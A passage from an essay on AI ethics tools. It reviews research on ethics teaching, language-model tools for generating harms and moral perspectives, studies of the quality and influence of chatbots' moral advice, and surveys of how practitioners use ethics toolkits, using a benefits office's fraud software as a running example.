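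All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, so students might have been responding to them rather than the arguments. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer therefore repeated the study in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), using assistants with various diets and showing the video to only half of the groups. The share of larger purchases that included meat again fell, from 51 to 42 per cent among the 113 students with receipts, while the purchases of 226 students who had not taken the classes did not change. The proportion who considered factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, whether or not they had seen the video. The effect may not last. In a similar experiment by Jalil and colleagues at Occidental College, in which economics students learned about meat, climate and health, meat purchases fell by about four percentage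 points but returned to roughly their old level by the end of the year.

These results are encouraging for accessible tools. The students had no deep background in philosophy, and they spent about as long on the question as a team might spend on a canvas. Unlike the developers who only read the ACM's code of ethics, they also discussed a choice they would face again at lunch. But Schwitzgebel and colleagues picked the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that people should eat less factory-farmed meat, so they could tell in advance which change would count as an improvement. Nobody can do that for a choice between accuracy and privacy. A class that moves everyone in one direction may also have persuaded them without teaching them to reason.

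The best-documented case involving computing students is at Northeastern University in Boston, where Kopec and colleagues studied short modules on values in design. Two philosophers taught the modules within ordinary computing courses, in one or two 100-minute sessions. In the artificial intelligence course, students argued about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident, listed the stakeholders and their conflicting interests, and looked for sources of bias in automated decisions. For homework, they analysed the values at stake in an application such as autonomous weapons.

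The students rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5, before and after the module. Of 431 students, 189 gave a usable pair of answers.

| Statement, in short | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral side of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Any design choice the law permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 |
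| Designers need the work of experts from other fields | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Before university, I was sure I only wanted to study computing or something close to it | 3.63 | 3.71 |

The last statement served as a check, because it concerns the past and the answers should not have changed. They rose by 0.08, as much as the answers about considering the moral side of each choice. Only the changes about values in design and about the law were significantly larger. The study also had no control group. However, students agreed that the module had made them better at noticing ethical implications (4.13) but not that it had made them better programmers (2.58), so they were not praising everything about it.

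Kopec and colleagues measured students' attitudes and opinions of their own progress, not how well they reasoned about a case. A student could agree more strongly that design is "value laden" just from having learned the phrase. The change in students' views about the law is more useful, because someone who thinks legality settles everything will answer most questions on an ethics form by citing the privacy notice. Harvard's Embedded EthiCS and similar programmes elsewhere are growing quickly, and Kopec and colleagues think they are more popular than the evidence so far justifies. They want researchers to follow students into their careers.

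Evidence that philosophy improves reasoning comes from much longer periods of study. In *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, Prinzing and Vazquez (2025) used data on more than 600,000 graduates of over 800 institutions, according to Wake Forest University. Students who chose philosophy already had stronger verbal skills and were more curious and open-minded. After adjusting for such differences, they still found that philosophy graduates did better than graduates in every other subject on tests of verbal and logical reasoning and on a measure of intellectual habits. Because the students chose their own subjects, unmeasured differences might explain part of the result.

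In a later article, *Studying philosophy does make people better thinkers*, Vazquez and Prinzing add that their data can't show whether graduates use these abilities for justice or for personal gain. This matters for ethics tools because an official who reasons well can also write a convincing excuse for Design X.

### Ethicists, facilitators and mixed teams

A benefits office won't train its whole purchasing team in philosophy, but it could rely on someone else's training. McLennan and colleagues have proposed that ethicists join medical AI development teams from the start. An ethicist at the company that makes the fraud software could question the collection of bank statements before anyone wrote the code for it. Digital Catapult's experience suggests that this would help, since its advisers often had to bring start-ups back to questions about data that the founders thought they had already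 answered.

But an ethicist is expensive, and colleagues may start leaving all the moral questions to that person. An ethicist whose salary depends on the product may also find it hard to say that the company should abandon it. Several of the interviewees who warned Morley and colleagues about retaliation mentioned Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher whose departure from Google in 2020 followed a dispute over a research paper.

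Facilitated workshops need less of an expert's time. In Google's "moral imagination" workshops, facilitators have helped engineering teams discuss the values in their own work. Only the facilitator needs a philosophical background, and the engineers do the reasoning, which gives them practice for decisions they will later make alone. The classes on eating meat suggest that one good discussion can affect what people do next, at least for a while. But a visiting facilitator won't be there when the team later changes the design, whereas an embedded ethicist might notice. A company could therefore reasonably use workshops for most products and keep its ethicists for those that people can't avoid using.

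Both arrangements treat ethics as something that one trained person brings to a team. Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues (2025) reject that idea in *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* and write that AI ethics expertise is "collective, rather than individual". In their view, it emerges when people who understand different parts of a system and its effects talk to each other. With the fraud software, a data scientist may know that a missed interview raises a claimant's risk score, and a carer may know why people miss interviews. Neither can see the whole problem alone, and a philosopher would not know about it without hearing from at least one of them.

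Hollanek and colleagues built a toolkit for complying with the EU's AI Act through a collaboration between academics in Britain and an AI company in Italy. They met online every week for about a year and a half and held two longer working sessions in person. An advisory board commented on subjects such as privacy law, machine learning and design for disabled people. The team expected product managers to be the main users because they deal with every part of a project. It wanted the toolkit to let a manager pass each task to the colleague best able to do it, so that no single user would have to know everything.

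The team was more varied in its skills than in its moral outlook. Both sides believed from the beginning that feminism and other movements against inequality should guide AI development, and they treated this agreement as a condition for working together. It probably made the project run more smoothly, but it also meant that they started with fewer moral disagreements than a typical workplace would have. They appointed the advisory board partly to avoid becoming an echo chamber. The paper describes how to build a tool jointly, but it doesn't show that groups who use the tool decide better. When expertise is shared, everyone can also assume somebody else has thought about the bank statements, so one named person still has to put the pieces together and notice what is missing.

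### Accessible tools and compulsory courses

Morley and colleagues want tools that require no deep background in philosophy, but in the same paper they call for mandatory courses for everyone training in data science, computer science or engineering. The courses would combine ethical theories with practical work, such as exercises in empathy, and would teach students not to confuse what is the case with what ought to be. The model is medical school, where all students are taught ethics.

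The two proposals are more compatible than they first appear. A few weeks of practical ethics does not amount to deep philosophical training, and the most valuable part of the proposed syllabus is the reasoning that no tool can supply. For example, a trainee who has learned to distinguish what is from what ought to be will not treat a customer survey as the answer to the question about rights. The courses are also meant for future practitioners, while the tools have to work for people already in their jobs.

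Offering training courses would conflict with keeping the tool usable without training if an employer made a course mandatory for using it, because that would shut out claimants and other affected people. It would also conflict if designers wrote the tool only for people who had taken a course. It is sensible to expect some training of the people who run the process and make the decision, but none of the people who come to explain how the system affects them.

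Practitioners who are already working have not taken the course. Morley and colleagues think these practitioners need more specific guidance until they gain experience, and recommend detailed case studies of well-designed products. A worked example of how another office dealt with bank statements would help an official more than a paragraph about Kant's ethics. But a small benefits office may have no such example and no ethicist to call, and its staff may well ask a language model.

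## Whether language models can supply the ethical perspectives

An official at such an office could paste a description of Design X into a language model and ask for a Kantian's objections, then a Confucian's, then those of a seasonal worker who has moved house three times in a year. The answers would arrive within a minute, in words the official could understand without philosophical training. This seems to meet both demands on ethics tools, though that depends on how good the answers are and what the official does with them.

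### Generating harms and affected groups

Several tools use language models to list what could go wrong with a planned system. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) partly automates the ethical matrix that Mepham designed for food and farming. The user describes the system and lists ways it might fail, such as raising a false alarm or missing a case. A language model suggests people the system could affect, including those affected indirectly, such as a job applicant's family. For each combination of person and failure, the tool produces the start of a short story in the second person. In one, you are a qualified applicant and the system has wrongly rejected you. Crowdworkers or a language model then finish the story by describing the harm.

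The team tried this on five imaginary systems, including one for loan applications and one for diagnosing disease, and collected 4,113 possible harms. The 98 crowdworkers and the model, GPT-3, produced similar numbers of distinct harms but different kinds, so the combined list was more varied than either list alone. GPT-3 is now very old, and a current model might miss fewer harms.

Nine professionals who work on responsible AI reviewed the lists and found harms and stakeholders they thought they would have overlooked. They also noticed that the difficulty had shifted from thinking up harms to reading a long list and deciding which ones matter. Mepham's columns were principles, while these are mostly errors, so the matrix draws attention to system failures and can miss harms from a system that makes no mistakes, such as fraud software that reads every claimant's bank statements.

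*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool for developers who are writing instructions for a language model. The tool finds reports of past AI incidents that resemble the developer's project, and generates a tree of possible uses, stakeholders and harms that the developer can edit. The researchers tested it on 42 people who build prototypes this way. Everyone first listed the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then did the same for a program that detects toxic text, a third of them using Farsight, a third a simpler version, and a third a document that combined Microsoft's questions about harm with a published list of harm types. Finally, they all listed the possible harms of an article summariser without help.

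People who had used Farsight found an average of 2.4 more harms in the last task than in the first, and users of the simpler version found 3.0 more. The document made almost no difference. At first most participants started from technical failures, such as a wrong summary, but many later started from who would use the feature and why. One participant admitted that they had had a "very American-centric point of view" and hadn't thought of a government using the technology to monitor phones.

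It is harder to say whether the extra harms were worth finding. Seven researchers, four of whom had written the paper, rated the likelihood and severity of the harms without knowing which tool had produced them. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the tools, but the raters hardly agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is no more agreement than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. None of the raters was chosen because the systems might harm them, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

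Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, rely more heavily on real events. Their tool, published in November 2026, compares a new product with 2,034 recorded AI incidents on features such as the technology, the setting and the users. It then shows the five most relevant incidents, with scenarios that a language model has written for the new product. Another language model preferred the tool's choice of incidents to a simpler method's in 86.2 per cent of comparisons, but the team checked only a sample of these judgements against human opinion.

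The more useful result came from 21 people who tried the tool. They pointed out things the original features had left out, such as which vulnerable groups a product affects, what safeguards it already has and which laws apply, so Tang and colleagues added 13 features. People who were familiar with AI but had no special training in ethics could therefore improve the tool's criteria for comparing cases. Reasoning from precedents is difficult because it also depends on judging which cases are alike.

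### Sorting cases by theory

Other researchers want the computer to do some of the moral reasoning. An early program called MedEthEx learned from a medical ethicist, who rated how strongly Beauchamp and Childress's four principles bore on each option in a case and picked the right one. The program worked out a rule that reproduced those choices. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) points out that MedEthEx needed one definite answer for each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

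In *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) replace a single answer with three scores for each case, for consequentialism (α), virtue ethics (β) and deontology (γ), which sum to 1. The case of the fraud software might get 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. A classifier then picks the best fit from 15 narrower theories, including Kantian ethics, Confucian virtue ethics and the ethics of care. On a set of 450 moral dilemmas, 30 for each theory, it was right 88.89 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing.

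An answer from the classifier counts as "right" here if it matched the label. Most of the dilemmas came from online forums, but the team used a language model, DeepSeek, to write more for theories that had too few. DeepSeek also supplied the three scores that the classifier used as input. The team chose DeepSeek because it agreed with human annotators more closely than other models did, but the test still measures, to some extent, how well the classifier can reproduce DeepSeek's version of the theories.

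The scores also leave out how serious a case is, which an official would need to know. Because they always add up to 1, they show only how the case divides between theories. A system that slightly inconveniences people and slightly intrudes on their privacy could get the same scores as one that ruins thousands of people and violates their basic rights. The office also can't decide whether to buy the software just from knowing that a complaint about secret data use sounds deontological. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not resolve conflicts between theories.

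### Deliberating among several views

Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, proposes a system that would try to resolve conflicts between ethical perspectives. It would first draw a "moral map" of a case, showing who is involved and what is at stake. It would then generate arguments from different theories and traditions and drop those that fall below a universal moral threshold, such as arguments for denying rights to a religious minority. Next, it would look for a solution that satisfies everyone, a compromise, or a way to compensate the losers. In one example, one patient wants a window open for the breeze and another can't stand the cold, so a robot nurse puts a quiet fan beside the first. The system would weigh the reasons against each other only if none of these approaches worked, using weights learned from the local community.

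This is much closer to how a good panel works than adding up scores is, because new facts can change the question. Yaacov objects to systems that apply fixed weights to an incorrect account of a case. For Design X, such a search might turn up the option of requesting fewer bank statements.

But the paper only sketches a system that nobody has yet built, and it leaves open whose judgements the system should learn from. The threshold is also less neutral than it sounds, because Yaacov would use it to exclude the view, held by some deontologists, that one must not sacrifice one person to save a million. Most people would probably side with Yaacov, but a Kantian using the tool might never learn that it had excluded a Kantian argument. If anyone builds the system, it should show users which arguments it has excluded and why.

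### Comparing a model's advice with an ethicist's

The best-known test of the quality of a model's moral advice compares it with "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column in which Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' dilemmas. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) had 900 people rate advice from Appiah and GPT-4o on 50 dilemmas. People rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. Nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should treat such findings with caution, given how difficult the dilemmas are.

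The word "perceived" in the paper's title matters because the raters may simply have liked the writing. A year earlier, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by university students without saying which was which. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher. The title of a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, gives its explanation.

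Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried to remove this problem by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. Besides 100 members of the public, they recruited people with more relevant experience: 69 business students and a panel of academics and clergy, 17 of whom responded. On 20 dilemmas that Appiah had answered after the model's release, participants found his advice and the model's about equally useful. When they had to choose, they preferred the model's 57 per cent of the time. The academics and clergy chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but so few took part that their true preference could easily be for Appiah's.

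A second experiment tested whether 642 people would want such advice. Before reading any, 72.6 per cent preferred to consult a human expert. Among people who read both pieces of advice and knew which was which, 53.2 per cent preferred the human's. When the source was hidden, this fell to 46.3 per cent.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that a language model can only produce moral nonsense, but weaker evidence that an office should follow its advice. Someone deciding whether to attend a cousin's wedding can judge whether a reply is useful. But a reply about fraud software could be clear and sympathetic and still leave out the seasonal workers, and readers who didn't know about those workers wouldn't notice the omission. The studies also tested only one piece of advice per dilemma, whereas an ethics tool has to represent several conflicting views fairly.

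### Inconsistent advice and its influence

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out. Some answers were in favour and others were against. They then showed one of these answers to people who had to judge either the switch or the pushing version of the trolley problem.

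The advice changed participants' judgements in both versions, and in the pushing version it reversed the majority view. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference. Yet 80 per cent said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 participants who later correctly identified both their adviser and the advice, so it may overstate the effect on people who pay less attention. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) also reports two studies, with 1,925 participants, in which ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's, although some decisions did not change.

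Later models gave more consistent answers, but this created a different problem. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) posed each dilemma 1,000 times to GPT-4o and 1,000 times to o1-mini, which OpenAI designed to reason longer before answering.

| Should I do it? | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the switch: GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
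| Pull the switch: o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Push the person: GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Push the person: o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

o1-mini almost always endorsed pulling the switch, so an official who consulted it would rarely have seen the view that doing so is wrong. It was also far more willing than the other model to endorse pushing the person, as a utilitarian would. Pfeffer and colleagues used only one wording for each dilemma and demanded a yes or no, which discourages a balanced answer. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may well behave differently. But the two models differed even though they came out only a few months apart, so an office that relies on a model's verdicts could find that they reflect a different moral outlook after a routine update. The office should at least record which model it used and rerun a few old cases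 after each update.

### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

An ethics tool can use a language model without having it give a verdict. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from Sorensen and colleagues (2024) between three forms of pluralism in language models. "Overton" pluralism means that one answer sets out the range of reasonable views. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas people accept in public debate.) "Steerable" pluralism means that the model adopts whichever view the user requests. "Distributional" pluralism means that the model's answers vary in the same proportions as a population's opinions.

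Suppose 60 per cent of residents think the benefits office should be allowed to treat frequent house moves as a sign of fraud. About 60 per cent of a distributional model's answers would support this rule. A steerable model would argue for or against it on request. An Overton model would include in a single answer both why some people support the rule and why others think it unfair to seasonal workers.

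An ethics tool mainly needs the Overton form, because a beginner doesn't know which views to ask for. Once the official has seen the range of views, a steerable model can develop one of them in more depth. The distributional form is the least suitable because it predicts opinions, while the office needs reasons to give the claimants who lose. This form could still help someone test a questionnaire before sending it to real people.

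The Overton form has its own difficulty, because somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, as in the debate about public reason. Anyone can see which lenses the designers of a paper canvas chose, but with a language model the choice may result from training that even its developers can't fully describe, and it can vary between answers.

### Whose Confucian is it?

A steerable model may follow some instructions better than others. Kim and colleagues tried to steer ten models to express particular values about as strongly as requested. The models responded more readily in some directions than others, and when a request combined several values, one strong value tended to dominate the rest. An official who asked for a view that balanced loyalty, fairness and freedom might therefore get one that mostly reflected a single value, and have no way to tell.

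The models also measured values unreliably. When several models rated how far a text supported or opposed a value on a scale from −10 to 10, one model's score was positive and another's negative in 48 per cent of cases. Disagreement fell to 29 per cent when the models ranked texts against each other. An office that wants a model's help with Designs X and Y would therefore do better to ask which one intrudes more on privacy than to ask for a score out of ten for each.

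A model's account of a tradition can also be fluent but shallow. GPT-4o drew much the same tree when Haghighi and colleagues told it that the user was Iranian, and a "Confucian perspective" on fraud software could likewise be a list of Western concerns with the word "harmony" added. Someone who knows the tradition would notice, but beginners using the tool may not have such a person to ask. Designers could ask people from each tradition to check sample answers before release. Users could put the same question to models from different companies, though models trained on similar text may share gaps.

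### Simulated stakeholders

Asking a language model to play a claimant is easier than finding one. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports one test of whether such imitation is accurate. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared predictions from GPT-4o and an older model with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations. The predictions rose and fell with the human ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad ones as worse.

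These were averages over a general group. Simulating a seasonal worker in a particular town would be harder, because the office often needs facts from that person that nobody has written down, such as that the local fruit farms make their workers change lodgings every six weeks. A newer model could predict every average correctly and still lack such facts.

The other objection is that the claimants would have no part in the decision, however accurate the simulation. A simulated claimant can't agree, refuse or appeal, and won't have to live with the result. If taking part has value in itself, as Tasioulas holds, the simulation provides none of that value. *Particip-AI* (2024) shows what asking real members of the public can add. Its participants think up uses for AI, then rate the harms and benefits of developing each one and of not developing it. Tools that start from a planned product make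 it easy to forget that the office could buy nothing.

*Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026) satirizes the idea that a system becomes acceptable once its settings match local preferences. Its imaginary company turns people, mostly the elderly, into food, and lets each community choose the values by which the software selects victims, with options such as a "Dignity-First" template. When residents complain in a survey, the company replaces their complaints with answers generated from demographic profiles. The paper doesn't claim that all work on aligning AI with values is harmful. But an ethics tool that only helped a team adjust the settings would be open to the same criticism.

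A model can suggest which stakeholders to invite, a modest use of simulated stakeholders that avoids most of these objections. The stakeholders that Farsight listed surprised several of its users, and an office that had never thought of carers could use such a list to find and invite some. But it would be a mistake to record the model's answers as the carers' own.

### Whether users stop thinking

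The official may also just copy the model's five paragraphs into the form. This would be quick, and the form would look better than most, but nobody in the office would have considered the bank statements, and nobody could answer a claimant's follow-up question. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (October 2026), which discusses whether "artificial moral experts" could improve their users, cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm's argument that AI makes it easier for people to act as if they had some form of intelligence than to acquire it. Better models could make copying more tempting. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (September 2026), evidence from health care suggests that people are more willing to follow an artificial agent's ethical recommendations if it seems intelligent.

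The Farsight experiment suggests the opposite, since the tool's users found more harms when they later worked without it. They had to pick harms they agreed with and would report to their colleagues, so they could not simply accept the list. The effect may have faded after the session, which lasted at most 90 minutes. Still, the result suggests that a tool's effect depends a good deal on what it makes people do with its answers.

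The professionals who reviewed AHA!'s lists disagreed about whether teams should see the lists at the start or only after trying on their own. Trying first seems safer, because advice strongly influenced people in the trolley experiments and few of them realised it. Reviewers could write down their own view of Design X, then read the model's and note what changed their minds. They could also add a sentence to the prompt asking for the arguments on the other side, as Krügel and colleagues suggest.

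### Why no benchmark can certify an ethical system

LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) that no test can benchmark a model's ethics. If they are right, an office can't avoid all this checking by choosing a model that has passed an ethics test. A benchmark scores a system's answers to a set of examples, so it needs correct answers to compare them with. Researchers have often used moral dilemmas as benchmarks, but philosophers design dilemmas to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions, and in LaCroix's view dilemmas have no right answer.

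Some researchers take the answers to ethical questions from surveys. In the Moral Machine experiment, people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. If a car were scored on how well it matched their choices, a high score would show only that it agreed with public opinion, but its manufacturer could still advertise the score as proof that the car was more ethical than a competitor's.

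LaCroix and Luccioni's deeper objection is that a test of whether a system is ethical assumes moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Some philosophers agree with Ayer that moral claims can't be true or false, and others think they are all false. If either group is right, the benchmark has nothing to measure. Even if moral facts exist, no set of examples can cover every rare situation, and a system may go badly wrong in one that nobody included.

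LaCroix and Luccioni's argument about realism proves less than they want. It shows that researchers have made a controversial assumption, but if realism is true and people know some of the moral facts, a test could include those facts. The argument about rare situations is stronger because it holds whether or not realism is true. It also allows for tests that can only disqualify a model. For example, a model fails if it recommends flagging claimants for having foreign surnames, whatever the right theory of ethics is, but rejecting the idea shows only that it got one easy case right.

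LaCroix and Luccioni prefer to talk about values rather than ethics, because people then have to say which values they mean and whose they are. This suits ethics tools, whose designers can't show that a model is ethical but can test whether it summarises Kant accurately, finds the stakeholders that a careful human team found, and gives the weaker side's best argument. If a supplier tells the benefits office that its model scored 96 per cent for ethics, the office should ask who decided which answers were correct, because the score depends on their values.

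## What studies of ethics tools in use have found

Researchers have mostly studied whether people like using ethics tools. That matters because an unused tool helps nobody, but staff at a benefits office can enjoy a workshop on an ethics canvas and still buy the software they had already planned to buy. Before asking staff to spend an afternoon on a canvas, the office would also want to know whether people who use it notice problems they would otherwise have missed, and whether they then decide differently. It should be as wary of a supplier selling an ethics canvas as of one selling an ethical language model.

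### What practitioners ask for

Morley and colleagues surveyed 54 practitioners. Of these, 91 per cent thought it very important to design AI products ethically, but few had much to help them do it. For every kind of resource in the survey, fewer people had used it than said they would find it useful. The gap was widest for practical material such as ethical design specifications, which 13 per cent had used and 28 per cent would have found useful. For codes of conduct, the figures were about 20 and 24 per cent.

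In a survey this small, those percentages represent about seven people compared with 15, and 11 compared with 13. Each resource appealed to fewer than a third of the practitioners, so they may have wanted different things, or had little interest in any of the resources.

The six people Morley and colleagues interviewed complained that there were too many frameworks. They also said that principles mean different things to different people, and that frameworks rarely define them or help people deal with those differences. One found AI ethics "tick-boxy". Another wanted to see excellent products to compare their own work with. Those who preferred enforceable standards wanted ones that people could relate to and act on.

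These practitioners wanted fewer frameworks and firmer definitions, which is awkward for anyone who wants tools to include more moral views. But a good clear rule may not exist, and a standard that left out the claimants' concerns would be bad even if engineers liked it. The interviewees were all based in Britain, and the team found them partly through Digital Catapult's own start-up programme. Morley and colleagues warn that some participants may have misunderstood the questions and may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

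Hladikova and colleagues tried to address complaints like these with a website that has pages for the stages of software development and an extra page for autonomous driving. Each resource in the site's inventory has a label for its moral basis. Consequence scanning is labelled as consequentialism, for instance, and a set of conditions for experimental technology as deontology. The labels make the tool look more plural than it is, because more than half of the entries are labelled "value sensitive design", which is a method and not a moral theory, and some of these are just code for protecting privacy.

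In January 2024, the team emailed a survey to 40 autonomous driving companies and received nine responses, two of them incomplete. All nine respondents found the tool relatable, and seven thought it flowed well, but only three said they would adopt it and three said they would not. Respondents asked for case studies, step-by-step instructions, a more conversational tone and help telling essential steps from optional ones. Some still found the language too high-level.

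Even if the six people who answered the question about adoption were a random sample of the industry, the true share who would adopt the tool could be anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent. They were not, since people who answer an email about ethics are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. A survey like this is much better for finding complaints than for counting them, because designers can learn from one engineer who can't follow an instruction, whatever the other 39 companies think.

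People in both studies asked for worked examples, which fit reasoning from cases better than a list of moral theories does. Neither group said whether considering several moral theories had helped them, so their requests don't show that practitioners reject plural tools, which they may never have used.

### Whom the tools are for

Few AI ethics tools seem to present several moral theories openly. For *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) searched for AI ethics toolkits in 2021 much as a practitioner would, and closely read 27 that showed some sign of real use. Almost none explicitly discussed ethical theories. One exception, the Design Ethically toolkit, briefly explained deontology and consequentialism as "duty-based" and "results-based". Others may rely on a theory without naming it. Wong and colleagues chose the 27 for variety, so the sample can't show what share of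 all toolkits omit ethical theories.

Most of the toolkits were for technical staff such as developers and data scientists. Technology companies made 16 of them, and 11 included open-source code. The toolkits did not require philosophical training, but they often required technical training, which excludes claimants just as effectively.

Many toolkits told users to involve stakeholders, but hardly any explained how. Microsoft's Harms Modeling toolkit recommended seeking information from people who might suffer harm, but the collaborators it listed for the exercise itself were developers, designers, managers and others who build the technology. Another toolkit called for "power-aware" engagement with the community but gave no steps. An official who followed that advice would still not know how to find seasonal workers, whether to pay them, or what to do if they disagreed with the director.

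The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit gave community groups questions to ask officials and suppliers, so a claimants' association could use it without waiting for an invitation.

Wong and colleagues found that the toolkits offered little help with disagreements inside companies. A set of cards from the design firm IDEO encouraged any team member to raise a "Pause flag" if something felt wrong, but this is much harder for someone on a temporary contract than for the head of the team. Only the Design Ethically toolkit offered resources for employees who wanted to organise.

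Ayling and Chapman (2022), in *Putting AI ethics to work*, compared 39 AI ethics tools with older methods such as environmental impact assessment and financial audit. Developers and their managers were the tools' main users. People who would use or be affected by the finished system seldom took part. Nearly all the tools were for internal self-assessment, and only five provided for outside checks or public scrutiny.

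All 16 impact assessments in the sample used a checklist or questionnaire, but only one called for a baseline study and none called for measuring change. In an environmental assessment, a baseline study might record the state of a river before anyone builds a dam, so that people can later work out the dam's effects. The benefits office would need to know how many honest claimants already lose payments by mistake. Without that figure, it can't tell whether the fraud software made things worse, let alone whether the ethics form made things better.

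Both reviews judged tools by their documents. In practice, teams may involve claimants far more or far less than the instructions require, depending on the facilitator's skill and the time available. The documents also date from 2021 or earlier.

### Whether companies use them

Use has grown since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025. In the earlier studies, many participants had never heard of the tools researchers showed them. Since 2023, many participants have said they already use such tools at work and adapt them to their own needs. These tools include a lot of software for testing models, so the growth doesn't mean that canvases and card decks have become common.

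Some of the best evidence of a change in attitudes comes from Vaast, a researcher who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people in their field had come to treat AI ethics as more important. Both rounds had the same participants, so the change can't simply come from recruiting a keener group the second time.

According to Deng and colleagues, earlier research by Michael Madaio found that practitioners rarely made fairness checklists part of their daily work. In a 2024 study, Madaio and colleagues found that data scientists and product managers rewrote checklist items and built them into their existing routines. One person interviewed by Morley and colleagues had wanted something similar, because they thought ethics was too much of a burden when it was "something else to do".

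If one team rewrites "Could this system treat some groups unfairly?" as a test of error rates by sex, and another rewrites it as an interview with customers, their completed checklists are no longer comparable. A company could reduce this problem by keeping a few items the same for every team and letting teams adapt the rest.

The obstacles to using ethics tools have changed less than the tools themselves. Deng and colleagues found that more than 120 of the 161 papers described practitioners who lacked expertise or training they needed. More than 120 also described companies giving ethics work a lower priority than other AI development. More than 100 reported that guidance was too abstract to apply, as the earliest studies had also found. Bughin's 2024 survey of over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe found that organisations still had trouble putting published guidelines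 into practice.

People can also use an accessible tool badly. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then tried to justify the model with the ones they had picked. The toolkit made this kind of ethics shopping easy. These practitioners lacked statistical knowledge, but someone who doesn't understand a canvas's questions about rights and utility could also pick answers to justify a model.

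Most of this evidence consists of what practitioners told researchers. Of the 161 papers reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two reported controlled experiments. People who work for a company with a public commitment to ethics may describe its practices too favorably. Only nine papers included participants from Asia. Most of the papers concern older kinds of machine learning, so they may be a poor guide to companies that now build generative AI. The review left out studies that dealt only with public bodies. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft makes several of the tools, though the review does not flatter the industry.

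### What evaluators measure

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, examined how people test AI ethics tools. They found 243 tools, selected a varied set of 27, and read 37 publications about them. Most evaluations focused on usability, or how easily the intended users can use a tool. For example, a researcher might ask an official to think aloud while filling in a form, and note where the wording causes confusion.

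Berman and colleagues distinguish this from efficacy, which is whether a tool can produce the desired result under ideal conditions, and effectiveness, which is whether it does so in ordinary use. With the tool, officials might find more problems with the fraud software in a laboratory with no time limit, but find none at work, where they have only a morning to complete the form.

In three of the publications, the tool's creators reported their own experience of using it. Others described a case where the tool seemed to help. Such reports can show what a tool might do, as the story of the attraction owners did for the canvas at EuroTravel, but not what would have happened without it.

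Evaluators also tended to study one person at a time, although people normally make decisions about AI in teams. They often examined whether a tool fitted existing ways of working but gave less attention to whether it changed them. These aims can conflict. If an office usually approves whatever the supplier recommends, a form that fits its routine may fail because it leaves that habit unchanged.

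Berman and colleagues could read only published work, so they may have missed better evaluations that companies keep private. An office choosing a tool can't use those evaluations either.

Some evidence suggests that tools help people notice more risks and harms. In one study that Deng and colleagues cite, practitioners said Google's People + AI Guidebook revealed risks to customers that they had overlooked. The Farsight experiment is stronger evidence, because it compared people who used the tool with people who didn't. But its participants didn't have to decide whether to build anything, so it doesn't show whether noticing more harms leads teams to change their products.

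### Whether tools change decisions

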